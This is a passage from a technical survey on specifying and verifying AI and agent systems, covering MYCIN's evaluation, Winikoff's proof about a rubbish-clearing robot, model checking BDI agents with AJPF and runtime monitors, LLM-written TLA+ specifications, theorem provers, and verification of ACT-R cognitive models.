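| Medical student | 30% | 3 |

MYCIN got the highest rating, so by this standard it was at least as good as the specialists. But the standard is doubtful, because experts' ratings don't always reflect how effective a treatment is. The lowest-rated specialist never missed a treatable microbe, while the highest-rated one did, though in only one patient.

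The raters also disagreed with each other. According to Buchanan and Shortliffe, two raters gave the same verdict on a treatment only 59% of the time, and for 53 of the 100 treatments there was no two-thirds majority either way. No program could have satisfied them all. In 37 of the 800 ratings, a rater was inconsistent, for example by rejecting a treatment identical to the one he had recommended himself. (Some raters may have been reacting to the doses, which they were supposed to ignore.)

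Even when experts agree, they may be poor judges. Rushby describes a University of Oregon study in which judges predicted students' grades. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.37 with the actual grades, where 1 would be perfect. A formula that gave every piece of information equal weight reached 0.60, so a program that copied the judges perfectly would have done worse than the formula.

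For a verifier, the most serious problem with an approval rate is that it doesn't specify which failures are acceptable. If experts reject 35% of a program's advice, they could simply prefer a different treatment, or the advice could be fatal. MYCIN's lapses look mild. In the three cases where it failed to win majority approval, it prescribed penicillin, while at least half of the raters preferred a combination of drugs. But ten cases are too few to rule out a rare fatal mistake.

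Rushby's solution is to write separate requirements for how well the system should perform and how badly it is allowed to perform. The first may have to stay vague, but the second can sometimes be stated exactly. For example, one expert system planned how to load army equipment onto transport aircraft, sometimes for dropping by parachute. The best plan was hard to define, but the aircraft had to stay balanced while the crew moved and dropped the load, and another program could check this by calculating the centre of gravity. In Meseguer and Preece's medical example, a diagnostic system must not ignore a life-threatening cause just because it is unlikely.

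A precise model of the domain can also replace the experts. Rushby suggests testing a program that diagnoses electrical faults by putting a fault into a mathematical model of the circuit, giving the program the resulting symptoms, and checking whether it finds the fault.

Engineers can therefore verify particular properties without a complete specification, and these may be the properties that matter most for safety. But a system can satisfy them without being useful, as when a loading plan keeps the aircraft balanced by leaving all the equipment behind.

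### Human-like or correct?

The same output can be right for one purpose and wrong for another. MYCIN's developers wanted good advice and did not try to reproduce how doctors think, whereas a psychologist's ACT-R model should reproduce people's mistakes.

In Wason's selection task, people most often choose the cards A and 4, but the correct cards are A and 7. A program that chooses A and 4 does well as a model of human reasoning but fails as an assistant that checks rules. The reverse is true of a program that chooses A and 7, since few people choose those cards. A psychologist must also decide whether the model should always give the most common answer or reproduce the full distribution of people's answers.

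*Patterns and Conflicts for the Specification and Verification of Cognitive Models*, by Mili, MacKlem and colleagues, recommends a separate specification for each aim. Its example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving three disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a disk on a smaller one. The functional specification covers the legal moves and the final position. The cognitive specification covers human characteristics, such as trial and error, not repeating the same mistake, and the average time taken. If the cognitive specification is too hard to formalise, a verifier can still prove that the model meets the functional one and leave the rest to testing. But the two specifications can conflict. If people sometimes put a disk on a smaller one by mistake, a model that reproduces the mistake is faithful to human behaviour but violates the functional specification.

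### A robot with a proof

Even when the aim is clear and the task is simple, a specification can be hard to get right. Winikoff (2010), in *Assurance of Agent Systems*, shows this with a robot that clears rubbish from a grid of squares, some of which have bins. The robot knows where the bins are. For each square, it stores how much rubbish it believes is there, or "unknown". Its program is written in a BDI language and amounts to six rules:

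- If the amount of rubbish on this square is unknown, look.
- If you are carrying nothing and believe that every square is clean, stop.
- If you are carrying nothing and believe that this square is clean, go to a square that you believe has rubbish or to an unknown one.
- If you are carrying nothing and believe there is rubbish here, pick up as much as you can.
- If you are carrying rubbish and there is no bin here, go to a bin.
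- If you are carrying rubbish and there is a bin here, drop the rubbish.

The robot's goal is to be carrying nothing and to believe that every square is clean. To prove that it always gets there, Winikoff defines a measure of progress, M:

M = h/2 + Σ w(ℓ)

Here *h* is the amount the robot is carrying, and the sum covers every square ℓ. If the robot has a belief about a square, w(ℓ) is the amount it believes is there. If the square is unknown, w(ℓ) is N + 1, where N is the largest amount on any square. M is zero exactly when the robot has reached its goal. Each action affects M as follows:

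- Looking replaces N + 1 with N or less, so M falls by at least 1.
- Picking up *t* units lowers the sum by *t* and raises h/2 by t/2, so M falls by t/2.
- Dropping *h* units lowers M by h/2.
- Moving leaves M unchanged, but the robot never moves twice in a row, because it only goes to squares where it will then look, pick up or drop.

Rubbish comes in whole units, so every action except moving lowers M by at least ½. M cannot fall below zero, so the robot must eventually reach its goal, however large the grid is.

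In an example run on two squares, X has three units of rubbish, and Y has a bin but no rubbish. The robot starts at X and can carry two units. N is 3, so each unknown square counts as 4.

| Action | Belief about X | Belief about Y | Carrying | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | unknown | unknown | 0 | 8 |
| Look | 3 | unknown | 0 | 7 |
| Pick up 2 | 1 | unknown | 2 | 6 |
| Go to Y | 1 | unknown | 2 | 6 |
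| Look | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Drop | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Go to X | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pick up 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Go to Y | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Drop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### What the proof leaves out

The goal is about the robot's beliefs, but its owner wants clean squares. This is the same gap between an event and a sensed event that kept the Airbus's spoilers locked at Warsaw. The proof assumes, without saying so, that whatever the robot believes about a square is true. Winikoff ran the program with false beliefs and found several kinds of failure:

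- If the robot believes that a dirty square is clean, it never goes there, and it finishes with rubbish still on the grid.
- If it believes that a clean square is dirty, it goes there and keeps trying to pick up rubbish that doesn't exist. M stops falling, and the robot never finishes.
- If it believes a square has one unit when it has three, it may pick up all three and subtract them from its belief, which becomes −2. No rule covers that number, and the robot eventually halts with an error.

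If the same subtraction gives −1, the robot recovers by luck, because the program uses −1 to mean "unknown". The proof also assumes that there is at least one bin, nothing blocks the robot's way and nobody drops more litter.

The specification has problems too. An obvious requirement is ◇clean, meaning that the grid is eventually clean. This is too strong if some of the rubbish is out of reach, because then no program can satisfy it. Winikoff therefore tries requiring success only where success is possible:

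(I ∧ ∃A ∈ A\*. [A]G) ⇒ [P]G

I stands for the assumptions about the starting state, A\* for all possible sequences of actions, G for the goal and P for the robot's program. [A]G means that G must be true after the actions A. Under the formula, if some sequence of actions would reach the goal, the program must reach it. But this is still too strong. Suppose there is a prize behind one of two doors, and an agent may open only one. Opening the right door wins the prize, so the formula requires the agent to win every time, although it can't know which door to open. A better formula would have to take account of what the agent knows.

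The formula ◇clean ("eventually clean") is also too weak, because a robot that takes ten years satisfies it. A reasonable time depends on how much rubbish there is and where it lies. Winikoff suggests comparing the robot with an ideal one, for example by requiring that its actions take no more than a fixed multiple of the least effort needed.

Proofs about programs also usually leave out the programs' users. Winikoff cites the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's count of about 1,100 computer-related accidental deaths up to 1992. Over 90% resulted from faulty interaction between people and computers, and no more than 3% from software errors. These figures are old and exclude injuries, but they suggest that checking code against its specification would have prevented few of the deaths.

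### Testing the assumptions of a proof

Tests revealed assumptions that the proof had hidden, while the proof covers grids too large to test exhaustively. Winikoff proposes linking tests and proof through a series of comparisons, each of which changes only one thing:

1. *Random tests and exhaustive tests of the program.* He ran the program from every starting state on a grid of four squares with up to three units of rubbish each. There were 35,840,000 states, and the runs took less than 44 minutes. They produced four kinds of unexpected behaviour, including the lucky recovery. A hundred random tests had found only two of these, but 1,000 found all four, so 1,000 seemed to be enough.
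2. *Exhaustive tests of the program and of an abstract model.* The model followed the definitions in the proof. It had the same problems as the program, except that it rejected every negative belief. Results about the model should therefore mostly apply to the program.
3. *Exhaustive tests of the model and the proof.* When Winikoff required at least one bin and started the robot with no beliefs about rubbish, the errors disappeared. This suggests that he had found the missing assumptions. With those added, the proof extends the result to larger grids.

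The exhaustive tests also show how slow the robot can be. With the assumptions in place, it travelled 6.18 squares on average, but 26 in four of the 57,344 starting states. If every starting state is equally likely, 1,000 random tests have about a 7% chance of including at least one of those four. On six squares, the average was 14.6 and the maximum was 56.

This is good evidence for a small program in a world that only the robot changes. Some tests started the robot with false beliefs, as a faulty sensor might cause, but nothing else interfered once it was running. If a person kept dropping litter, the robot could go on cleaning forever. Winikoff calls the approach tentative and leaves open how much confidence it justifies.

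### Specify first or debug first

In the 1980s, some researchers thought that AI should give up on writing the specification first. Partridge and Wilks's *Does AI have a methodology different from Software Engineering?* contrasts SPIV (specify, prove, implement, verify) with RUDE (run, understand, debug, edit). In SPIV, engineers state exactly what the program must do, prove that their method does it, write the program and check it. AI developers mostly used RUDE. They ran a rough program, worked out why it behaved as it did, changed it and ran it again, until the results were good enough.

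Practical software engineers often left out the proof, but Partridge and Wilks point out that these engineers still needed a complete specification and a clear verdict on every output. Neither is possible for English. Whatever set of meaningful sentences a linguist defines, ordinary speakers can produce a meaningful sentence outside it. A sentence may also have several interpretations that are more or less adequate depending on the context. Partridge and Wilks therefore wanted to replace correctness with adequacy, which they describe roughly as the absence of major failings.

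They thought developers should change how they worked. RUDE needed techniques for changing a program without gradually ruining its structure, and they admitted that a version of RUDE that produced reliable software was not close.

Their argument works against a complete specification of what English sentences mean, but not against a partial specification of what a program does with them. A verifier could still prove that a robot never drives at a door it believes is closed, whatever anyone says to it. The two ways of working also differ less in practice. Rushby reports that people who use formal verification develop the program and the proof together, changing each in response to the other. Winikoff similarly proved his robot correct, ran it, found faults and added the missing assumptions.

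### Specifications written by language models

Language models could make specifications much easier to write. *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes the task as translating a user's informal intent into specifications that a computer can check. Tools such as GitHub's Spec Kit already organise AI coding around requirements written in ordinary language, but software cannot mechanically check a program against them.

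Language models have done poorly at writing whole specifications in TLA+, a formal language with its own model checker. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested 25 open-weight models on 26 specifications with four prompting methods. With the best method, 24.9% of attempts had valid syntax and 8.6% passed the model checker, although one small model passed on 14 of the 26 specifications. Nothing passed with the other three methods, but this was partly because of missing modules and directory conflicts, so those zeros are weak evidence about how well the models understood the task.

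In *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and Spencer, 2026), the strongest model tested wrote a correct specification 16% of the time, and 26% when given the interface names to use, so some failures were only mismatched names. Open models were correct at most 1% of the time. All the models wrote valid TLA+ far more often than correct TLA+.

These tests compare a model's work with properties that people have already written down, but a user with a new requirement has no such properties to compare with. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) calls a specification sound if it allows only behaviour the user intends, and complete if it allows all of it. (Soundness and completeness mean something different when they describe a logic's rules of derivation.) "The door is never open while the lift is moving" is complete but unsound, because it also allows a lift that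 never opens its door. A specification that requires a robot to clean squares it can't reach is incomplete, because it rules out a robot that does everything its owner could want. No program can check that a specification is both sound and complete, because only the user knows what the user intends.

A program can still help the user check whether a formal specification matches the requirement. *claimcheck* (Amster and Baker, 2026) has one language model translate the specification back into English without access to the original requirement. Another model then judges whether the translation means the same thing as the requirement. Amster and Baker assembled 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements, in four formal languages, to measure how often the statement matches the requirement.

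The judge's verdict is an opinion, like the specialists' ratings of MYCIN, so the user still needs to read the translation. For Winikoff's robot, an accurate translation would be "the robot eventually carries nothing and believes that every square is clean". A user who wants a clean floor would have to notice that this only requires the robot to believe the floor is clean.

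## How agent-oriented software engineering verifies agent programs

The proof about Winikoff's robot covered only what the robot believed about the floor, although its owner wanted the floor to be clean. Researchers who verify BDI agents mostly accept this limit, because they can read an agent's beliefs directly from its memory, while the state of the floor also depends on sensors, motors and people. They therefore prove that the agent makes the right decisions given its beliefs, and use other methods to check how accurate those beliefs are.

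### The reasoning cycle

A BDI agent repeats a short cycle of sensing, choosing and acting. Ferrando and colleagues describe the cycle of Gwendolen, a BDI language that its designers built with verification in mind:

1. The agent asks its environment for perceptions and turns them into beliefs. New beliefs can create new intentions.
2. It selects one intention.
3. If that intention has no steps yet, the agent looks for a plan that fits and adds the plan's steps.
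4. It carries out the first step, puts the intention at the back of the queue and starts again.

A plan fits if its trigger matches the event behind the intention and its guard, a condition on the agent's beliefs, is true. The main plan of the cruise-control agent has these parts:

- *Trigger:* the agent acquires the goal of being at the speed limit.
- *Guard:* it believes that it can accelerate, and does not believe that it is already accelerating or already at the limit.
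- *Steps:* drop the belief that the car is braking, add the belief that it is accelerating, tell the car to accelerate, and wait until the belief "accelerating" has gone.

A separate rule specifies when the agent can accelerate:

can_accelerate ← safe ∧ ¬driver_accelerates ∧ ¬driver_brakes

As in the Tweety program, the agent treats any statement it cannot derive as false. When its only belief is "safe", it concludes that it can accelerate, but it withdraws that conclusion if the driver then brakes. Another plan makes the agent brake when it loses the belief "safe", unless it or the driver is already braking.

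A program like this is easier to verify because its beliefs, goals and intentions are explicit lists and a designer writes every plan in advance, so the verifier knows everything the agent could try. The verifier would lose some of this advantage if the agent learned new plans. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, add that explicit logic is relatively easy to inspect. They propose a robot for nuclear waste stores that could answer an inspector's questions. If the inspector asked why it couldn't go to a place, the agent would try out the instruction without moving and report what stopped it, such as a rule about keeping away from the storage drums.

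The agent's inputs are simple too. Other software compares the car's speed with the limit and passes the agent only a yes or a no. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) argues for this division between an agent that decides and control software that carries out the decisions. The traditional alternative is to describe both in one hybrid automaton, a set of states that each have equations for how quantities such as speed change. Checkers for hybrid automata have to track the possible values of those quantities, so engineers can't easily check the decision-making separately. The checkers also scale badly as decisions become more complex. Engineers often simplify by letting the automaton make any decision, and the checker then reports dangers that the real agent would have avoided.

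### From translating agents to running them

The first tools for model checking BDI agents translated them into models for SPIN, a model checker that engineers already used for communication protocols. In 2002, Michael Wooldridge and colleagues presented MABLE, a programming language for agents with beliefs and goals, whose compiler produced a SPIN model. A year later, Rafael Bordini and colleagues translated AgentSpeak(F) for SPIN. AgentSpeak(F) is a version of AgentSpeak, the ancestor of most BDI languages, that limits the size of its data to keep the number of states finite.

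With this approach, a mistake in the translation can hide a fault in the agent. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) avoids the problem by running the agent's own program. Most BDI languages run on top of Java, through an interpreter that reads the agent's plans and carries out the reasoning cycle. AJPF runs this interpreter on Java PathFinder, a special version of the software that runs Java programs. Java PathFinder can save the complete state of a running program and return to it later, so AJPF can proceed as follows:

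1. It runs the agent until more than one thing could happen next, for example because a sensor might or might not detect something.
2. It saves the state and follows the first possibility.
3. It compares the run with the property as it goes. If the property fails, it prints the run as a counterexample.
4. When the run ends or reaches a state that AJPF has already explored, it goes back to the last saved state and follows the next possibility.
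5. If no possibilities are left and no run has broken the property, the property holds on every run.

AJPF runs the interpreter, so ¬driver_brakes means the same during the check as it does on the road. The check therefore doesn't need a theory of default reasoning.

AJPF's main drawback is that it is slow. In the cruise-control study, it explored 7,378 states in just over 12 minutes, or about ten a second. NASA's check of the propellant plant was much faster because that checker represented whole sets of states as formulas, while AJPF has to run the interpreter to get from each state to the next. But AJPF checks the program that will control the car, whereas the NASA engineers checked a model of the plant's software.

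AJPF still needs a model of the environment. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with the least restrictive one, in which the sensors may report any combination of facts at any time. A property that holds in this model holds however the world behaves, as long as the list of possible reports is complete.

### Reading beliefs from the program's data

Properties in AJPF combine temporal operators such as □ and ◇ with five operators about the agent. In Dennis and colleagues' definitions, *f* is a single fact about named things, such as "the human is free".

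| Formula | When it is true |
|---|---|
| B(f) | The agent's program can derive *f* from its beliefs |
| G(f) | *f* is one of the agent's goals |
| I(f) | *f* is one of its goals, and it has selected a plan for reaching it |
| A(f) | The last action that changed the environment was *f*, and this agent performed it |
| P(f) | *f* is true in the environment, which may be a simulation |

For example, *Verifying autonomous systems* describes a robot that searches for survivors after an earthquake. AJPF verified this property:

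□ (B(can_leave) → (B(found) ∨ B(area_empty)))

It means that whenever the robot believes it can leave an area, it believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty.

Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff's logics of the early 1990s, which gave BDI agents their formal theory, define belief quite differently. They extend Hintikka's possible worlds to all three attitudes. An agent has one set of worlds that fit its beliefs, another that fit its desires and a third that fit its intentions, and each world branches into different possible futures. Logicians call the usual rules for belief KD45, after four principles:

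- *K:* if the agent believes P and believes "if P then Q", it believes Q.
- *D:* it never believes a contradiction.
- *4:* if it believes P, it believes that it believes P.
- *5:* if it does not believe P, it believes that it does not believe P.

Desires and intentions follow only K and D. Real programs can break all four principles. The hospital robot broke K when it had not yet applied its rule about locked doors, and D when it believed that the door was both open and not open. Many agents have no beliefs about their own beliefs, so they break 4 and 5. A proof in Rao and Georgeff's logic therefore applies to an ideal reasoner. The logic also doesn't specify how to find the possible worlds in a running program.

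AJPF avoids these problems because it defines an agent's beliefs as what its program can derive. An agent with few rules believes little more than what is on its list. But the definition depends on the programming language, so the same formula can mean different things for agents written in different languages.

The operators are also less expressive than Rao and Georgeff's. *Verifying autonomous systems* proposes the general principle that an agent never intends to achieve something it believes would eventually lead to a bad situation. A verifier can't write this principle in the language that Dennis and colleagues define, because "achieving this would lead to something bad" is not a single fact. The verifier has to identify particular dangers and write a property for each, so AJPF won't check for a danger that nobody thought of.

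### What the proofs guarantee

The usual safety property is □¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues replace it with:

□ B(¬bad)

In their words, this means that the agent "never believes that something bad happens". More generally, they want to prove that the agent never deliberately chooses an option it believes is unsafe. Even with such a proof, the agent can still cause an accident if its beliefs are wrong or an action has an effect that nobody foresaw.

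Engineers settle for proving properties of an agent's decisions, rather than their outcomes, because nobody has an exact model of the real world. Any proof about outcomes depends on assumptions about how the world behaves, and these may be so deeply embedded in the model that its users never notice them. A proof about decisions needs fewer assumptions, and engineers can add others explicitly.

*Verifying autonomous systems* also compares agents with human pilots. Safety analyses usually assume that a pilot with the right information will try to keep the aircraft safe, and rarely examine the pilot's choices further. Engineers can check an agent's choices in detail. They can also distinguish a robot that caused harm because it was misinformed from one that knew about the danger and went ahead.

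One weakness of the comparison with pilots is that an agent can satisfy the property through ignorance. In Gwendolen, what the agent cannot derive counts as false, so an agent that cannot derive "bad" counts as believing ¬bad. If its only hazard sensor fails without warning, it will never believe that anything bad is happening and will still satisfy the property, whereas a pilot would notice a blank instrument panel. *Verifying autonomous systems* covers only the agent's decisions and acknowledges that the accuracy and reliability of its beliefs must be analysed separately.

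Engineers can strengthen a result by adding assumptions about the world. The proof about the rescue robot does not rule out that the robot will miss a survivor under the rubble. If the engineers assume that its sensors detect every survivor and its motors work correctly, they can conclude, by hand or with a theorem prover, that the robot will either find someone or leave an area that really is empty.

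They can also combine results about several agents. In the same scenario, the searching robot sends a trapped survivor's location to a second robot, which lifts the rubble. AJPF checks each robot separately, and a short proof combines the two results with the assumption that messages arrive. This avoids exploring every combination of the two robots' states, where state explosion would be worst.

Another example is a satellite that has to stay on a particular path. Nobody can prove that it will always believe it is on the path, because something might knock it off. AJPF verified that if the satellite notices it has left the path, it will form an intention to return. Assuming also that its navigation software works, it will eventually believe it is on the path and continue to believe it. If its thrusters can fail beyond repair, a weaker property still holds: eventually the satellite either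 always believes it is on the path or has told ground control about the problem.

The failed proofs were useful too. One showed that the satellite could try to go to two places at once if it received an order to move somewhere else while it was recovering. This is good evidence that the method finds real faults in decision-making, including those that depend on when a message arrives.

The third example is an agent for an unmanned aircraft. The team chose a very small part of the UK's Rules of the Air and translated three rules into properties. One rule requires two aircraft that approach head-on, with a danger of collision, to turn right. The property was:

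□ (B(objectIsApproaching) → B(direction(right)))

This property leaves out the danger of collision, so it is stricter than the rule. AJPF can't determine whether it is what the regulator wants, because that is a matter of validation. The translation was still worth doing, because trying to verify such rules can reveal inconsistencies in them.

### Checking the cruise-control agent

The cruise-control agent shows what happens when engineers add assumptions. The assumption described earlier, that no driver presses both pedals at once, was only an illustration. In their experiments, Ferrando and colleagues made two others:

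- The driver accelerates only when it is safe.
- The car does not reach the speed limit until the driver has accelerated at some point.

The first of these, like the assumption about the pedals, rules out four of the sixteen combinations the sensors can report. The second rules out six of the remaining twelve until the driver first accelerates, and none after that.

They checked this property:

□ (B(safe) → □◇(B(safe) ∨ B(braking)))

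It means that once the agent has believed it is safe to accelerate, then from any later point it will eventually believe either that it is safe or that the car is braking. The opening condition is needed because the agent brakes only when it loses the belief "safe", so an agent that never had this belief might never brake. Like ◇clean for Winikoff's robot, the property sets no deadline.

| Environment model | States explored | Time |
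|---|---|---|
| No assumptions | 7,378 | 12 min 7 s |
| Both assumptions | 2,947 | 4 min 33 s |

The assumptions reduced both the number of states and the time to about 40% of the original. This is a modest reduction, and because the property also holds without the assumptions, they served only to save time here.

Ferrando and colleagues then changed the agent so that it no longer overrode the driver. Without assumptions, the property was now false, because a driver who kept accelerating in unsafe conditions could stop the car from ever braking. With the assumption that drivers accelerate only when it is safe, AJPF proved the property. In a motorway simulator, the researchers could make the same agent's car crash by accelerating when it was unsafe. AJPF's proof was still correct, because it covered only drivers who meet the assumption.

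### One description for the model and the monitor

To detect such cases, Ferrando and colleagues use their assumptions a second time, in a runtime monitor. An engineer writes the assumptions in a simple language with three kinds of statement:

- *When:* the agent can have one belief only while it has another. For example, it believes that the driver is accelerating only when it believes that it is safe.
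- *Before:* one belief or action must come before another belief.
- *Cause:* an action always produces a certain belief. For example, the command to open a camera mast always leads to the belief that the mast is open.

A compiler turns these statements into a trace expression, a formula that defines which sequences of events may occur. Another program uses this expression to generate the environment model for AJPF. Each time the agent reads its sensors, the model picks one of the permitted combinations at random, and AJPF explores every possible choice.

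The monitor uses the same trace expression while the real system runs. It receives each new belief and each action as an event, and keeps track of which events may come next. For the assumption that the driver accelerates only when it is safe, it needs three states:

| What the agent believes | Events that change the monitor's state | Event that violates the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Neither "safe" nor "driver accelerates" | "Safe" appears | "Driver accelerates" appears |
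| "Safe" only | "Driver accelerates" appears, or "safe" disappears | None |
| Both | "Driver accelerates" disappears | "Safe" disappears |

In the simulator, the monitor reported a violation at the moment of the unsafe acceleration. The last row covers a case that is easier to overlook, in which the driver starts accelerating when it is safe but the road ahead then becomes unsafe.

The monitor took about half a millisecond per event on average and used hardly any extra memory. In tests with up to 500 events, its response time did not increase with the number of events. It did not prevent the crash, though, because it only reports that the system has left the conditions the proof covers. If this happens during testing, engineers can correct the assumption and repeat the proof, but in service a person or a failsafe needs to take over. Ferrando and colleagues add that some violations are harmless,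 and they leave telling which ones are dangerous to later work.

The second assumption seems likely to cause false alarms. The agent is meant to bring the car to the speed limit without the driver's help. If it succeeds before the driver has touched the accelerator, the monitor will report a violation. The assumption is a mistake in the description of the environment, and AJPF cannot detect it because AJPF takes that description as given. Running the monitor on ordinary drives would quickly reveal the mistake.

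The method also relies on its translators being correct. If the generated model left out a situation that the monitor accepts, the proof would not cover that situation, and the monitor would not raise an alarm when it occurred. Ferrando and colleagues hope to prove that the generated environments match the trace expressions.

### The Mars rover

In their second case study, Ferrando and colleagues could not get a result without the assumptions. An agent controlled a simulation of NASA's Curiosity rover, which had to patrol four points on Mars and move its mast and arm at some of them. They checked that whenever the rover believes it is at the first point with its mast open and its arm closed, it will eventually believe it is at the second with its mast closed and its arm open.

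The environment could supply eight beliefs, which gives 256 combinations each time the agent looks. Without assumptions, AJPF ran out of memory and crashed. Ferrando and colleagues then added nine:

- Three "before" statements required the wheels, mast and arm to be ready before the rover could complete a movement.
- Two "when" statements prevented it from believing that the mast, or the arm, was open and closed at once. These alone reduce the 256 combinations to 144.
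- Four "cause" statements meant that commands to open or close the mast and arm always worked.

With these assumptions, AJPF explored 10,438 states in 51 seconds and proved the property.

The last four assumptions are risky because machinery can jam. To test the monitor, Ferrando and colleagues made the simulated mast fail to open. After the command to open the mast, the monitor accepted only one event, the belief that the mast was open. The rover's next event was a command to turn its wheels, so the monitor reported a violation. The monitor responds to events and has no clock, so it would not have detected the jammed mast if the rover had waited. Its average response time was 0.68 milliseconds.

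The two studies are good evidence that the method works on agents with a few dozen plans or fewer. Both used simulations, and the researchers who wrote each agent also wrote the assumptions. The studies therefore don't show how often such assumptions fail on a real road or planet.

### Proving properties with theorem provers

Model checking has been the most common approach to verifying agents. Abu Bakar and Selamat (2018), in *Agent systems verification*, reviewed research from 1995 to January 2017. They found 358 papers, kept 193 after removing duplicates and irrelevant work, and then followed citations to reach a total of 231.

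| What the papers covered | Share |
|---|---|
| Verification during design | 49% |
| Verification during development | 27% |
| Verification at run time | 25% |
| Model checking and related formal methods | 44% |
| Testing and debugging during development | 17% |
| Temporal properties | 19% |
| Properties of what agents know | 9% |

(The 44% represents 96 papers, which would be 42% of 231, so it seems to be a percentage of a smaller total.) The review counts the techniques researchers proposed but doesn't show how well they worked. Half of the papers concern designs, which may differ from the programs people eventually write.

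Researchers in this field use theorem provers less often. In the early 2000s, Steven Shapiro, Yves Lespérance and Hector Levesque built a verification environment for CASL, the Cognitive Agents Specification Language, on the theorem prover PVS. A CASL specification describes what agents know, what they want and how their actions change the world. The proofs are therefore about the specification, and programmers still have to make sure that their program follows it.

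*Machine-checked Verification of Cognitive Agents* (Jensen, 2022) formalises a framework for verifying agent programs in Isabelle/HOL, another theorem prover. Any verification tool's own rules may be wrong. To address this, the definition of what an agent program does and the rules for reasoning about it are both written in Isabelle, which checks each step in deriving the rules. The paper does not show that anyone can verify a large agent this way.

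Mendez and Kampik (2025), in *Can Proof Assistants Verify Multi-Agent Systems?*, tried to connect proofs with programs that run in ordinary software. They wrote a market in which agents buy and sell items through a trusted mediator, using a language called Soda. One compiler translates Soda into Scala, which runs alongside Java programs, and another translates part of it into Lean, where a person can prove things about it. They chose a very simple property, that changing an item in a list does not change the length of the list. The proof is by induction:

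- If the list is empty, there is nothing to change, so its length stays at 0.
- If the item to change is the first one, the new list has a new first item and the same remaining items, so the length is the same.
- If the item is further along, the first item stays and the change happens in the rest of the list. The rest is a shorter list, and the induction assumes that the property already holds for it. Its length does not change, so neither does the length of the whole list.

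The result covers lists of any length, which a model checker that explores states one by one could not show. The simplest definition of length is easy to reason about, but it crashes on an ordinary computer when given a list of 10,000 items. Mendez and Kampik therefore wrote a faster definition for the running program and proved that both always give the same answer.

In performance tests, the market handled up to 2,048 users, 16,384 items and 524,288 transactions, at about 4,000 transactions a second in the largest test. These figures measure only speed, and the proof covers only part of the program. The theorem about lists would still hold if the mediator paid the wrong seller. The proof does not cover the Java libraries, including the one agents use to communicate. Mendez and Kampik leave the agents' reasoning cycles, which AJPF checks directly, to future work.

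### Checking recorded behaviour against rules

Mendez and Brännström (2026), in *Composable Verification Pipelines for Multi-Agent Systems*, also use Soda, but they check a record of what agents did. The record, called a trajectory, alternates between states and the actions that agents took in them. Their program processes it in stages:

1. It divides the trajectory into transitions, each with a state, the actions taken and the next state.
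2. For each transition, it works out which actions the rules inhibit.
3. It pairs every transition with every rule.
4. It checks each pair and reports whether the transition obeys the rule.

The work grows in proportion to the number of rules times the length of the trajectory, so there is no state explosion. Mendez and Brännström also prove that the program always finishes.

In an example about misinformation, an agent that is informed about a topic shares a lie. The rules forbid informed agents to share lies, so the program rejects the trajectory. A second version of the model adds emotions, and its rule forbids an informed agent to share lies only if the agent's emotions agree with its beliefs. When the trajectory records that the agent was emotionally conflicted, the program accepts it.

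Mendez and Brännström call this effect non-monotonic because adding information reversed the verdict. But the checker's logic is classical, and the verdict changed because they rewrote a rule and added a fact to the record, much as the verifier of the Tweety program replaced a line of the program's completion.

The larger version of the example has two changing facts, four possible actions and eight rules. Mendez and Brännström timed the method on trajectories made by repeating a short pattern, and the running time grew roughly in proportion to trajectory length. The method could therefore handle long records of behaviour, even from agents whose programs nobody can inspect. But it checks only the trajectories it is given, whereas AJPF explores every run that the agent and its environment model allow.

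## Verifying models built in cognitive architectures

AJPF checks a BDI agent by running the agent's own interpreter. Researchers who verify ACT-R and Soar models have mostly translated them for existing model checkers instead, so they also need to check that the translation is faithful. ACT-R models are usually meant to behave like people, and the parts that make them human-like are the hardest to translate.

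### How ACT-R works

In ACT-R, a chunk is a unit of factual memory with labelled slots. In *An Operational Semantics for the Cognitive Architecture ACT-R*, Gall and Frühwirth use the example of a child who has just learned to count. One of the child's chunks has 2 in its "number" slot and 3 in its "successor" slot.

Separate modules handle memory, vision, hand movements and the current goal. Each module has one or more buffers, and a buffer holds at most one chunk at a time. A production rule is an if–then rule that can read the buffers but not the rest of memory. It can change the chunk in a buffer, clear the buffer, or request a new chunk from a module. The child's counting rule is:

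- *If* the goal buffer holds the current number X, and the memory buffer holds a chunk with number X and successor Y,
- *then* change the current number to Y, and request a chunk from memory whose number is Y.

ACT-R repeatedly looks for rules that match the buffers, chooses one and fires it, which usually takes 50 milliseconds of simulated time. If the child is at 2 and has just recalled that 3 comes next, the rule changes the current number to 3 and requests the successor of 3. When that chunk arrives, the rule can fire again.

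Often several chunks fit a request or several rules match, and ACT-R then chooses between them using numbers it learns from experience. Each chunk has an activation, which is higher if the model has used the chunk recently and often. ACT-R retrieves the most active chunk, and that chunk's activation also determines how long recall takes. Each rule has a utility, which depends on how well the rule has worked before.

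### How a bug can decide the fate of a theory

To test a theory of how people solve a task, psychologists write it as an ACT-R model, run the model many times, and compare its error rates and response times with those of human participants. *But does it really do that?* (Langenfeld, Westphal and colleagues, 2018) points out that this comparison tests the theory only if the model implements it correctly. A bug can lead psychologists to reject a true theory by making the model's results differ from the human data, or to accept a false one by making them match.

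Langenfeld and colleagues define three kinds of defect:

- *Deadlock.* The model has not finished its task, but no rule can fire.
- *Incorrect mental model.* The chunks that the model stores in memory differ from the ones the theory predicts.
- *Timing infeasibility.* No setting of the memory parameters lets the model finish in the time available to human participants.

They looked for these defects in their own model of spatial reasoning. According to the theory behind it, someone who reads "a is to the left of b" and "c is to the right of b" imagines the three objects in a row, then checks a conclusion such as "a is to the left of c" against that row. Ten of the model's rules build the row, and some differ only slightly. Simulating all 16 possible pairs of premises is tedious, and because parts of ACT-R behave randomly, a faulty model may still work correctly on the runs someone watches.

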